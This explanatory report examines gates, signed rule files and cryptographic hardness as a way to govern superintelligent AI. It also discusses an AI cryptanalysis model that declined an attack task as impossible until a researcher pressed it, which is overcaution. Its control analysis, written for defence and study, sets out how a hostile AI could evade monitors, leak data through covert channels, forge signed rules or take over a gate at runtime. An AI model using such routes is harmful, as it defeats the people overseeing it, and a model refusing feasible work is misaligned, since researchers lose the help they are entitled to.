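# Cryptographic and computational prevention of violations as a substitute for detection in governing superintelligent AI

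## Preventing a violation and detecting one

Rules for AI systems are usually enforced by detection. Someone watches the system, notices when it breaks a rule, and then stops it, repairs the damage or penalises whoever is responsible. The alternative is enforcement by design, in which engineers build the rule into the hardware and software around the system so that a forbidden action fails. Cryptography protects data this way, since strangers can't read a well-encrypted file even if nobody is guarding it. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply this idea to controlling AI, in some cases explicitly to superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including finding flaws in the defences around it. The approach is attractive because a more intelligent system is harder to watch, but its intelligence doesn't reduce the number of tries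 it needs to guess a random key.

### One rule, enforced two ways

Suppose an AI runs part of a power grid. It reads loads and voltages from sensors and sends commands to circuit breakers. The grid operator's one rule is that no command may leave more than 50,000 households without power.

Under monitoring, the AI's commands go straight to the breakers. Software scans a log of the commands and alerts an engineer when something looks wrong. The engineer then works out what has happened, cuts off the AI's access and switches the supply back on. With a gate, the AI's computer is connected only to a small controller, which stands between it and the breakers. The controller adds up how many households would be without power after a command, forwards the command if the total is 50,000 or less, and discards it otherwise, so no engineer has to act. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025)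 presents a gate of this kind for a self-driving car, with digital signatures protecting the gate's rules.

A violation is an action or computation that the governing rules forbid, here any command that leaves more than 50,000 households without power. What counts as a violation depends on the specification, the precise formal statement of the rule, so cutting the power to a single hospital is not a violation under this rule. Detection means learning that the system is attempting a violation, is committing one or has already committed one, so that someone can respond. Whoever runs the system is responsible for some responses, and the society around it for others. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), for instance, covers "control, monitoring and intervention" in its chapter on control, and incident response in its chapter on societal resilience.

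Unreachability means that, under stated assumptions, no sequence of actions open to the system leads to a violation. A gate that checked each command in isolation could not ensure this, because it would let the AI black out 40,000 households and then another 40,000. The gate must also track the current state of the grid through trustworthy sensors.

Both arrangements involve inspecting commands, but prevention makes each command wait for the result. McCann (2026), writing from a company with a commercial interest in such controls, draws the same distinction in *The Two Boundaries*, where a monitor becomes a gate once it has the authority and the means to block an action.

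### When detection governs

Human law relies mostly on detection. This works tolerably well because someone usually notices the offence in time, that person or the police can respond, and the harm can be undone or at least contained. It also helps that most people want to avoid prison. There is reason to doubt each of these conditions for a superintelligent system.

Wang and colleagues point out that a processor core executes billions of instructions per second, while a human needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action. At three billion instructions per second, a core executes 300 million instructions before the engineer can begin to move. This is a good argument against relying on the engineer, but a weaker one against detection itself, because software can also monitor the system and react in microseconds. If that software reacts before the command takes effect, however,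 it is acting as a gate and preventing the violation. If it reacts afterwards, it still depends on the harm being reversible.

Noticing a violation at all may be the harder part. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) observe that current detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, and that models may behave differently in a test than in use. McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the pathways by which a system can act, and each action takes a pathway independently, the chance that at least one of *n* actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. These figures give the chance of an unobserved action, so they overstate the danger from a well-behaved system, whose unobserved actions are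 nearly all harmless. For a hostile system, the independence assumption understates the risk, because such a system would look for the uncovered 1% and use it on purpose, perhaps on its first try.

After a violation is detected, someone has to respond to it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Detection at that point does little good. An engineer can restore a city's power, but cannot revive a patient who died when a ventilator stopped, or recall a copy of the AI that has spread to outside computers.

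Sanctions are the least promising item on the list. A fine deters only an offender who owns something and wants to keep it. A threat of shutdown deters only if the system's goals give it a reason to avoid shutdown and it expects that humans could still shut it down after the violation. A system that planned its violation well would first have made sure they couldn't. Developers can still face sanctions, which may make them more careful but don't deter the system itself.

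### Four grounds for calling something impossible

If watching is this doubtful, the alternative is to arrange things so that the violation cannot happen. "Cannot" covers four quite different situations.

A violation may be impossible because the AI has no physical connection to the equipment involved. If no wire or radio link runs from the AI's computer to the neighbouring region's breakers, no software on that computer can move them, however clever it is. This guarantee holds only if the survey of connections finds all of them, including a maintenance laptop that someone plugs into both networks once a month.

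An AI may be unable to commit a violation because it lacks the information it would need. The standard example is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a truly random key of the same length that the correspondents use once and destroy. Every possible message of that length corresponds to some possible key, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's essay on their own RAND report, describes two people who turn to the one-time pad as a last resort because the AI eavesdropping on them keeps gaining abilities, up to the invention of new physics.

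Information can also be computationally unreachable, meaning that it is present but extracting it takes too much computation. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a 256-bit key. If all eight billion people on Earth each contributed a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, and each core tested one key per clock cycle, the expected search time would still be about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. This estimate covers only brute-force search, so the argument also rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely believed claim that no feasible method solves the underlying mathematical problem. Wang and colleagues go further and say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a cryptographic system only by exhaustive search, which nobody has proved.

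The remaining way to make a violation impossible is to deny permission. The grid AI may know which command would black out the city, and may have a line that leads towards the breaker, but the gate discards the command. This kind of impossibility depends on the gate working, not on mathematics. In McCann's terms, training an AI to behave well makes a violation unlikely, whereas a gate makes it impossible. A gate in the strict sense also differs from a human deciding case by case, because it applies a fixed test and isn't open to conversation. Years ago the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence that tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it, and according to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, he often won.

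Real designs combine these methods. The grid controller relies on permission for its decisions, on the absence of wires that would let the AI bypass it, and on computational hardness to stop the AI from replacing its rules, so an attacker needs only one of the three to fail.

### The reference monitor and the confinement problem

Gates of this sort are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, partly because separate machines for separate purposes cost so much. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that studied the problem. Computer security had until then concentrated on keeping outsiders out, but the panel was more worried about a malicious user who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the machine from inside. An AI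 with a job to do is in much the same position, since it already has access and would be useless without it.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind that program may do. Anderson attached three demands:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or its checks mean nothing.
- It must be always invoked. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism themselves and have to meet the same demands.
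- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all of them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the user's behalf, as it had to for every input and output. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. It was not safe from tampering either, since attackers had already broken in several times.

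Those attackers were "tiger teams", groups who tested security by trying to defeat it, and none of their known efforts had failed. Anderson still thought little of the method, because a failed attack would show only that the system's security was unknown. (More generally, computability theory shows that watching a program can reveal violations but can never rule them out.) Anderson also acknowledged that the reference monitor assumes that the system knows who its users are, that locks and procedures protect the machine room, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. The development plan includes "security surveillance" both among the stopgaps for existing systems and under longer-term research, so the panel apparently did not expect the reference monitor to make surveillance unnecessary.

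*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. Even if access control keeps the program from touching anything it shouldn't, the program can still give wrong answers or smuggle the data to the program's owner. Detection is of some use against wrong answers, which leave evidence the customer can use to claim restitution, but of very little use against leaks, which generally leave no sign. Lampson therefore asked how to make a program unable to leak data, which is the confinement problem.

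Preventing a program from leaking data is hard. The program can encode data in the bill for its services. It can hold a file open or leave it closed, and its owner can read one bit each time they try to open the same file. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the machine detects the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. Covert channels may be slow and noisy, but with suitable coding they can carry a message reliably as long as the sender has any effect on what the receiver observes.

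Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, is sufficient to prevent leaks. Lampson judged it "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output go through the operating system. In his more workable scheme, the customer specifies in advance how the program may behave on every outward channel, and the operating system makes it conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks instead. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The grid AI has one that no household limit restricts. By choosing which of two harmless breakers to operate at noon, it sends one bit to anyone who can see the street lights.

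### Keys, hashes, signatures

Cryptography matters here because a gate runs on software and rule files, which an attacker can change. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value, often 256 bits, and changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. Some files must share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but with a good hash function nobody can find two such files in feasible time. Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are long random-looking numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. A signature is a value that only the holder of the private key can produce and that anyone with the public key can check.

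Suppose a regulator sets the 50,000 limit. Following the procedure in Wang and colleagues, the regulator's offline computer calculates *h* = Hash(rules) and sends *h* to a chip in a USB key. The chip computes *s* = Sign(private key, *h*) without releasing the private key. Someone copies the rules and *s* to the grid controller, which hashes the file it receives and loads it only if *s* matches that hash under the regulator's public key. If an AI intercepts the file and changes 50,000 to 5,000,000, the hash changes and the controller rejects the file, so the channel between regulator and controller needs no protection.

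A valid signature shows that someone used the private key to sign exactly these rules. It does not show that the rules are wise or current. Last year's laxer version still has a valid signature, so Wang and colleagues have the gate check a version number too.

Security claims also depend on a threat model, which lists what an attacker is assumed to be able and unable to do. Wang and colleagues assume that their AI has complete knowledge of the design and source code, unlimited intelligence and the worst possible intentions. They also assume that it cannot physically attack hardware, and explicitly exclude a robot that solders the AI's output directly to the control circuits. Their system might be unbreakable under these assumptions but trivial to break if the AI had one more ability.

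The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the grid, it includes the controller's program and operating system, its chips, the sensors, the table of households per breaker, the regulator's private key, and the people who can use that key. Most of what Anderson set aside in 1972 is part of this trusted base.

### What replacing detection would mean

Under full substitution, once the gate and its cryptography are in place, the rule would hold without anyone having to detect violations. Wang and colleagues come close to claiming this, within their threat model, when they call for protection that works without real-time human intervention. Under partial substitution, the gate prevents the violations that people can specify and route through it, and detection covers the rest. McCann holds a view of this kind, with structural controls as the foundation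 and other safeguards on top, and concedes that a gate will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also expect a mixture of prevention and detection. They hypothesize that strong safeguards would "deny, delay, and expose" hostile actions, giving humans time to detect and respond to them.

Detection might still be just as necessary, but for different things. Instead of judging whether the AI's commands look suspicious, people would need to find out whether a stranger has opened the controller's cabinet, whether someone has copied the private key, or whether a mathematician has found a faster way to break the cipher. Watching a locked cabinet is probably easier than watching an AI more capable than the people watching it, but a copied key is one of Lampson's leaks and may leave no trace.

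So the question for each mechanism is what someone would still have to notice, and how soon, for its guarantee to hold. A mechanism can fully replace detection only if nobody has to notice anything.

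## What cryptography can promise against a superintelligent adversary

If the grid AI could forge the regulator's signature, it could write its own rules and the controller would load them. No alarm would go off, because a forged signature passes the same check as a real one. A gate that relies on signatures therefore works only if forgery is infeasible, even for an attacker that may be far better at mathematics than any human.

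### What a security proof shows

Cryptographers define security through a game. For a signature scheme, a challenger creates a key pair, gives the attacker the public key and signs any messages the attacker asks for. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message that the challenger never signed. The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation has more than a negligible chance of winning.

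A security proof is a method for turning one program into another. Suppose some program wins the game within a day. The proof shows how to build a second program around it that solves a named mathematical problem in not much more than a day. The problem might be finding an unusually short step between two points of a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. If nobody can solve the problem in that time, nobody can break the scheme by winning the game within a day. The proof doesn't establish how hard the problem is, so its difficulty has to be assumed, and this is called the hardness assumption.

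Proofs can also contain mistakes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model exposed an error in the published proof for KINDI, an encryption scheme that once competed to become a US standard. Even a correct proof covers only what the game includes. The attacker in the game sees messages and signatures, but a real attacker may also be able to measure how long a computation takes. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) gives an example using RSA, a widely used public-key scheme. A naive RSA program works through the private key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for every 1, so anyone who times the program learns something about the key.

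### Unlimited intelligence and unlimited computation

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with infinite intelligence but finite computing power. It would know the best possible algorithm but would still have to run it on existing chips.

An attacker with unlimited computation could always find the regulator's private key by brute force. The procedure for generating key pairs is public, so the attacker can run it with every possible random input until it produces the regulator's public key and the matching private key. Therefore no public-key scheme, including any digital signature scheme, can be information-theoretically secure.

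A public-key scheme is secure against human attackers as long as none of them has found a fast way to break it. An infinitely intelligent attacker would find any fast method that exists, so the hardness assumption, that there is no such method, has to be true. Nobody has proved it for any public-key scheme, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Mathematicians have failed for decades to find a fast method, which is good evidence that the next mathematician will fail too, but weaker evidence that none exists.

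### The key search and what it omits

Wang and colleagues imagine eight billion people each running a 128-core, 3 GHz processor, which together would test 3.07 × 10²¹ keys per second. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, about 1.16 × 10⁷⁷. On average, finding the right one would mean searching half of them, which would take 1.9 × 10⁵⁵ seconds.

Against a good symmetric cipher, where both sides share one secret key, nobody knows a method much better than such guessing. Signatures are different because the public key is mathematically related to the private one, and an attacker can exploit that relationship. For a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, a common choice for signatures, the best published methods on ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁸ steps. The same eight billion people would finish in 3.5 billion years. That margin is still comfortable, but these methods already take about 10³⁸ times fewer steps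 than guessing the key.

Quantum computers change both cases, but by very different amounts. Grover's algorithm speeds up plain guessing. It starts with a superposition of all possible keys and repeats an operation that slightly raises the probability of measuring the right key. For *N* keys it needs about (π/4)√*N* repetitions, or about 2.7 × 10³⁸ for a 256-bit key.

Suppose every core in the imaginary fleet were a quantum computer that managed one repetition per clock cycle. The repetitions have to follow one another, so splitting the search among *k* machines makes it only √*k* times faster. With about 10¹² cores, the gain is a factor of a million:

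2.7 × 10³⁸ ÷ (10⁶ × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 9 × 10²² seconds ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ years

This is some 200,000 times the age of the universe, so the 256-bit key remains secure. The quantum fleet would find a 128-bit key in about 80 minutes, while the ordinary fleet would need 1.8 billion years. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm beats Grover's by more than a constant factor when the search has no structure to exploit. Long symmetric keys are therefore about as secure as computational security gets, as long as the cipher has no such structure.

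Shor's algorithm exploits structure. An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. The algorithm picks a number *a* and considers the remainders of *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on after division by *n*. These repeat after some number of steps *r*. With *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainders run 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, so *r* = 4. Then *a*^(*r*/2) − 1 = 3 and *a*^(*r*/2) + 1 = 5, which are the factors of 15. (For larger numbers one takes the greatest common divisor of each result with *n*, and sometimes has to try another *a*.)

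When *n* has 600 digits, nobody knows a quick way to find *r* on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can calculate the remainders for a superposition of exponents and make them interfere, so that a measurement reveals *r*. The work grows roughly with the cube of the length of *n*. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes the attack take only about eight times as long, so longer keys are no real defence. A variant of the algorithm recovers the private key behind an elliptic-curve signature.

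Wang and colleagues give factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves as examples of well-established hardness assumptions. Shor's algorithm solves all three. Their design could use signatures based on other problems, but its guarantee depends on someone choosing the right ones.

No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this, but estimates of the required size keep falling. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million imperfect quantum bits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million, running for less than a week. A paper of 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to make the attack on RSA-2048 even more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

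### How hardness assumptions have failed

Direct breaks of established cryptography are rare. In 2023 Cloudflare counted RC4, designed in 1987, as the last cipher to fail catastrophically, and SHA-1, designed in 1995, as the last hash function to suffer a big break. AES, the standard symmetric cipher, had "barely a scratch" after 25 years.

Newer schemes have done worse, and SIKE is the most worrying example. It was a post-quantum scheme, built on a problem that Shor's algorithm does not solve, and it had reached the fourth round of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to choose new standards. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it in less than an hour on a single ordinary computer. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* reports that they used a theorem about "gluing" elliptic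 curves together, which Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography. (Despite the headline, SIKE was a candidate and never a standard.) The theorem was older than SIKE, but connecting the two took someone who knew both subjects well. A superintelligent system would presumably be very good at making such connections.

Human scrutiny does filter out weak schemes. Fluri and colleagues list 47 NIST candidates with practical breaks, of which only SIKE got past the second round. But human scrutiny also lets through schemes whose flaws humans tend to overlook.

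### AI cryptanalysis in 2026

The March 2026 survey *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* maintained that language models could find errors in cryptographic code but could not attack the underlying mathematics, a view that was outdated by the end of that summer.

In July, Fluri and colleagues published a test in which five models attacked 191 schemes, mostly NIST candidates. Each attack was a program that had to win the security game against fresh keys. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 schemes for which humans already had practical attacks. They may have remembered some of those attacks from published papers, but two Anthropic models also independently found the same previously unreported way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. The models did not break the full versions of deployed ciphers such as AES.

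Later that month, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in the lattice behind HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme still in NIST's competition. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000, and that a human who did not specialize in lattices acted mostly as project manager. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack recovers a key for HAWK's smallest version in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. The break was much like SIKE's. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said in Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*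 that the model had creatively combined existing methods that nobody had connected before.

The same model sped up the best attack on AES reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The earlier attack takes around 2⁹⁹ steps, so the speedup makes no practical difference. The model first declined the task on the grounds that further improvement was impossible, and looked for new ideas only when a researcher pressed it to. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, that models give up when published work describes an approach as blocked. Using agents set up to resist this, they produced thirteen practical attacks on weakened ciphers and hash functions for less than $1,000 in model costs. One attack solved a public challenge that had stood for fifteen years, to break 6 of the 22 rounds of a version of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3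 hash standard. If today's models fail to break a cipher, that is therefore only weak evidence that the cipher is hard to break. Anderson drew the same conclusion about failed tiger-team attacks in 1972.

The results of late November and December concern NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity keeps keys short and calculations fast. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with an unreleased model, that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem but much more slowly than an exponential. At the sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks that were already impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*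 (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, calls its scale "galactic". One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be enough. Still, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other findings had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

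Nobody has published an AI-found attack that breaks a standard scheme at full strength, though an unpublished one may well exist. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics, rather than the code, of cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat, but they have withheld the methods and the names of the affected schemes. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

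Outsiders have had to guess the rest. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasons that a quantum attack would not be urgent without a big advance in quantum hardware. His inference is unconfirmed, but if he is right, the 3.5 billion years calculated above is too high by an unpublished factor.

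The two companies told the government what they had found, but a hostile system that found the same weakness would keep it secret. The first sign could be a forged rule file with a valid signature.

### What a gate can do about it

The usual advice is to move to post-quantum schemes now and to expect some of them to fail. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. For the grid controller, this would mean accepting a rule file only if it carries two valid signatures, say one from ML-DSA and one from a scheme that relies only on a hash function, so a forger would have to break both. Hash-based signatures are large, but a regulator who changes the rules a few times a year can tolerate the size.

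CIRG also recommends agility, the ability to replace an algorithm quickly. This is harder for a gate than for a website. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that the US National Security Agency wants buyers to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because some chips can't change how they check the signatures on their own software. A controller that can change must be able to recognise a genuine order to switch schemes, and an AI that can already forge signatures under the old scheme can issue that order itself. Operators therefore have to make the switch before the old scheme is broken, or somebody has to visit the controller in person.

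Signatures are easier to protect than secrets in one respect. An attacker can store encrypted files today and read them once the encryption is broken, but a forged rule file will not work after the controller has stopped accepting the old signature scheme.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Some protection needs no hardness assumption. In their RAND work, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that limits of computation, information and physical manipulation can serve as the basis for safeguards even against an arbitrarily intelligent attacker. They treat each limit as a primitive, a building block for protocols, and then ask what capabilities the attacker would need to defeat those protocols.

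In the example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI named AIvan wants to read. AIvan can discover keys stored on a networked computer, so the defenders move the keys offline. They then add Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio signals, and adopt post-quantum algorithms. Only after these steps do they fall back on the one-time pad.

To encrypt with the pad, Alice flips each message bit where the key has a 1, so the message 1011 under the key 0110 becomes 1101. AIvan sees 1101, which could equally be the message 0000 under the key 1101, or 1111 under 0010, and no amount of intelligence helps him choose. The key has to be truly random, and physics helps the defenders here. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that chaotic systems amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until even a reasoner with unlimited computing power cannot predict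 them. Commenters objected that an intelligent system would steer the world instead of predicting it, much as a good pinball player keeps the ball where it is controllable. This is a fair point about power in general, but it matters less for a noise source inside a box that stays sealed.

The pad requires a key as long as all the messages Alice and Bob will ever send each other, and someone has to carry that key between them. If they use any part of it twice, AIvan can combine the two transmissions to cancel out the key, leaving the two messages mixed together and often readable. They also still need the earlier layers, because the pad is useless if AIvan can read it off a disk.

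Secrecy does not stop tampering either. If AIvan guesses that a message contains the figure 50,000, he can flip the right bits and turn it into 90,000 without knowing the key. Tampering is the more important threat for a gate, and information theory offers a remedy here too. Suppose the regulator and the controller share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, below a large prime *p*. To send the number *m*, the regulator attaches a tag, which is the remainder when *a* × *m* + *b* is divided by *p*. An attacker who sees *m* and its tag cannot tell which of *p* equally likely pairs of *a* and *b* produced it, and each pair gives a different tag for any altered message. With *p* near 2¹²⁸, one forgery attempt succeeds with probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, however powerful the attacker's computer is. The regulator must use fresh numbers for every message. The controller must also hold a secret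 that would let a thief forge rules, whereas under a signature scheme it holds only a public key that is useless to thieves.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater claim that each such layer would raise the odds that someone notices AIvan and make him use more time, computation or energy. They do not claim that the layers would make anyone invulnerable.

People have already beaten safeguards of this kind without superintelligence. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, crossed the air gap around an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Some of its components carried valid signatures because the attackers had stolen private keys from two Taiwanese companies. A Faraday cage doesn't stop a person from walking out with a memory stick, and a bandwidth limit does little to protect a 256-bit key, which is only 32 bytes long.

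This is a strong objection to the safeguards as people build them, but it doesn't refute the limits themselves. Stuxnet's creators bypassed the mathematics without guessing a 256-bit key or decrypting a message protected by a properly used one-time pad. A superintelligent system could do the same, with better odds of finding flaws in cryptographic software or persuading a key holder. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence about whole systems, including their staff and supply chains, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that it still has to be tested.

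They also depend on defenders having time to observe and adapt, but the attack on HAWK took 60 hours. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027.

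## A signed rule checker between the AI and the machinery it commands

A signature protects only the rule file, and a gate still has to enforce the rules. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published a detailed design for such a gate, the Governable AI framework, with a formal proof of its security and a prototype.

### From command to actuator

Wang and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and GPS send data to a controller, which also operates the steering, motor and brakes (the actuators). The AI runs on a separate computer and can affect the car only by sending messages to the controller. The gate, which they call the rule enforcement module, is a program on the controller.

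Suppose the AI orders a sharp turn at motorway speed. The module uses the sensors to work out the car's current state, including its speed, and passes the command and the state to a rule engine. One rule sets a maximum steering angle for each speed and replaces any larger angle with that maximum, so the steering receives a gentler turn than the AI ordered. If the rules offer no safe substitute, the module sends the steering nothing (a "no-operation") and may return an error so that the AI can try again.

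Traffic specialists would draft the rules in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter inside the module would translate them into a formal language. This language has no recursion or probabilities, and every rule must be equivalent to a Boolean expression, a decision tree or a finite state machine, so that software can check whether the rules cover every case. The interpreter is part of the trusted base, because a signature would not reveal a mistranslated rule.

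The regulator signs the rules as in the grid example. The module's developers must also sign its program, using a different key on a second offline computer. A regulator can also require several signatures, for example from five of nine officials, before a new set of rules becomes valid.

When the controller starts, it checks the signatures on its bootloader, then its operating system, then its rule enforcement module, with the help of a security chip called a trusted platform module. It does not run any software without a valid signature. The rule enforcement module then checks the rule file.

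The operating system also reserves the actuator ports for the module. In the prototype, a small program inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rejects any attempt to open the port that doesn't come from the module's process.

### Nine attack paths

Wang and colleagues distinguish three classes of threat. An AI may issue an unsafe command by mistake (T1), issue one with malicious intent, for instance because someone has hijacked it (T2), or attack the safety mechanism itself (T3). The module handles mistakes and malice in the same way, since it looks only at the command. An AI that attacks the module is the harder case, and the design relies on three assumptions to deal with it:

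- **H1:** The AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices.
- **H2:** The AI attacks only through software and networks. This includes software attacks on hardware components, but not physical ones.
- **H3:** Humans can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the critical system from threatening human society. The rules need to cover only current and near-future risks, because humans can update them.

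They then list nine attack paths, each with a defence.

| Attack path | Claimed defence |
|---|---|
| P1: The module has a bug | Short code, limited inputs, exhaustive testing and formal verification |
| P2: The rules have a gap | None needed, given H3 |
| P3: The AI reaches the actuators without going through the module | Separate devices, and ports that the operating system reserves for the module |
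| P4: The AI alters the module | Signature check before loading |
| P5: The AI takes over the operating system | The trusted computing platform checks the system and its startup |
| P6: The AI takes over the trusted computing platform | The platform protects itself, given H2 |
| P7: The AI takes over the signing software | The same signature check, on offline computers |
| P8: The AI alters the rule file | The module checks the file's signature |
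| P9: The private key leaks | The key never leaves its chip, given H2 |

The defences depend heavily on each other. The operating system reserves the ports, so an AI that takes over the operating system can also reach the actuators. The operating system, the module and the signing software all rely on the trusted computing platform to detect alterations, and the rule file relies on the module and the signing software. Five of the nine defences therefore fail if the platform does. Wang and colleagues give little reason to trust the platform beyond saying that it can protect itself against software attacks, and such attacks have sometimes succeeded against trusted chips.

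### What the formal proof shows

The proof starts with H3 in symbols. Let rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) be the command that comes out when the AI issues command *c*, the rules are *q* and the system is in state *s*. H3 becomes the claim that there is a rule set *q* such that, for every *c* and every *s*,

rectify(*c*, *q*, *s*) ∈ AcceptableCommand(*s*).

Wang and colleagues add three axioms about cryptography: each public key has exactly one private key, verifying a signature with the matching public key gives back the signed data, and two files have the same hash only if they are identical.

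The argument then runs as follows:

1. The controller loads a module *m* only if verifying the signature on the genuine module gives hash(*m*).
2. With matching keys, verification gives the genuine module's hash, so *m* has the same hash as the genuine module and must be identical to it.
3. By the same reasoning, the rules that the module loads must be identical to *q*.
4. The genuine module computes rectify by definition, so the loaded module does too.
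5. By H3, every command that comes out is acceptable.

The axiom about hashes is false if taken literally, because some different files must share a hash. Wang and colleagues know this and dismiss the chance of a collision as astronomically small. That is reasonable for accidental collisions, but an attacker looks for them on purpose. The accurate assumption would be that nobody can find one in feasible time. Stating it requires a model of an attacker with limited computing power, which the proof does not include.

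Step 1 has a more serious gap, because it assumes that the signature belongs to the genuine module. An attacker would supply its own module with its own signature. Ruling this out requires unforgeability, which the signature game in the previous section defines but which does not follow from the three axioms. Wang and colleagues mention unforgeability when they discuss the signing software, so they could add it to the proof. The conclusion would then depend on the same hardness assumptions as any other signature scheme.

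H3 is also much stronger in symbols than in words. Because *c* can be any command, including none at all, the rules must produce an acceptable result even when the AI stays silent. Doing nothing is usually fine for a circuit breaker, but if a car is heading for a wall, the rules have to trigger the brakes without a command. Because *s* can be any state, there must be an acceptable command even for a car that is already skidding off a bridge. The proof doesn't help show whether humans can write adequate rules, since H3 already assumes the conclusion drawn in step 5.

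### The right program, taken over while it runs

Step 4 relies on a genuine program continuing to behave as its developers wrote it after the controller loads it. Many real attacks change a program's behaviour while it is running. In the textbook case, a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for an incoming message but does not check the message's length. Someone sends 200 bytes, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to execute. If it does, the sender can make the program do something else. The file on the disk has not changed, so its hash and signature are still valid.

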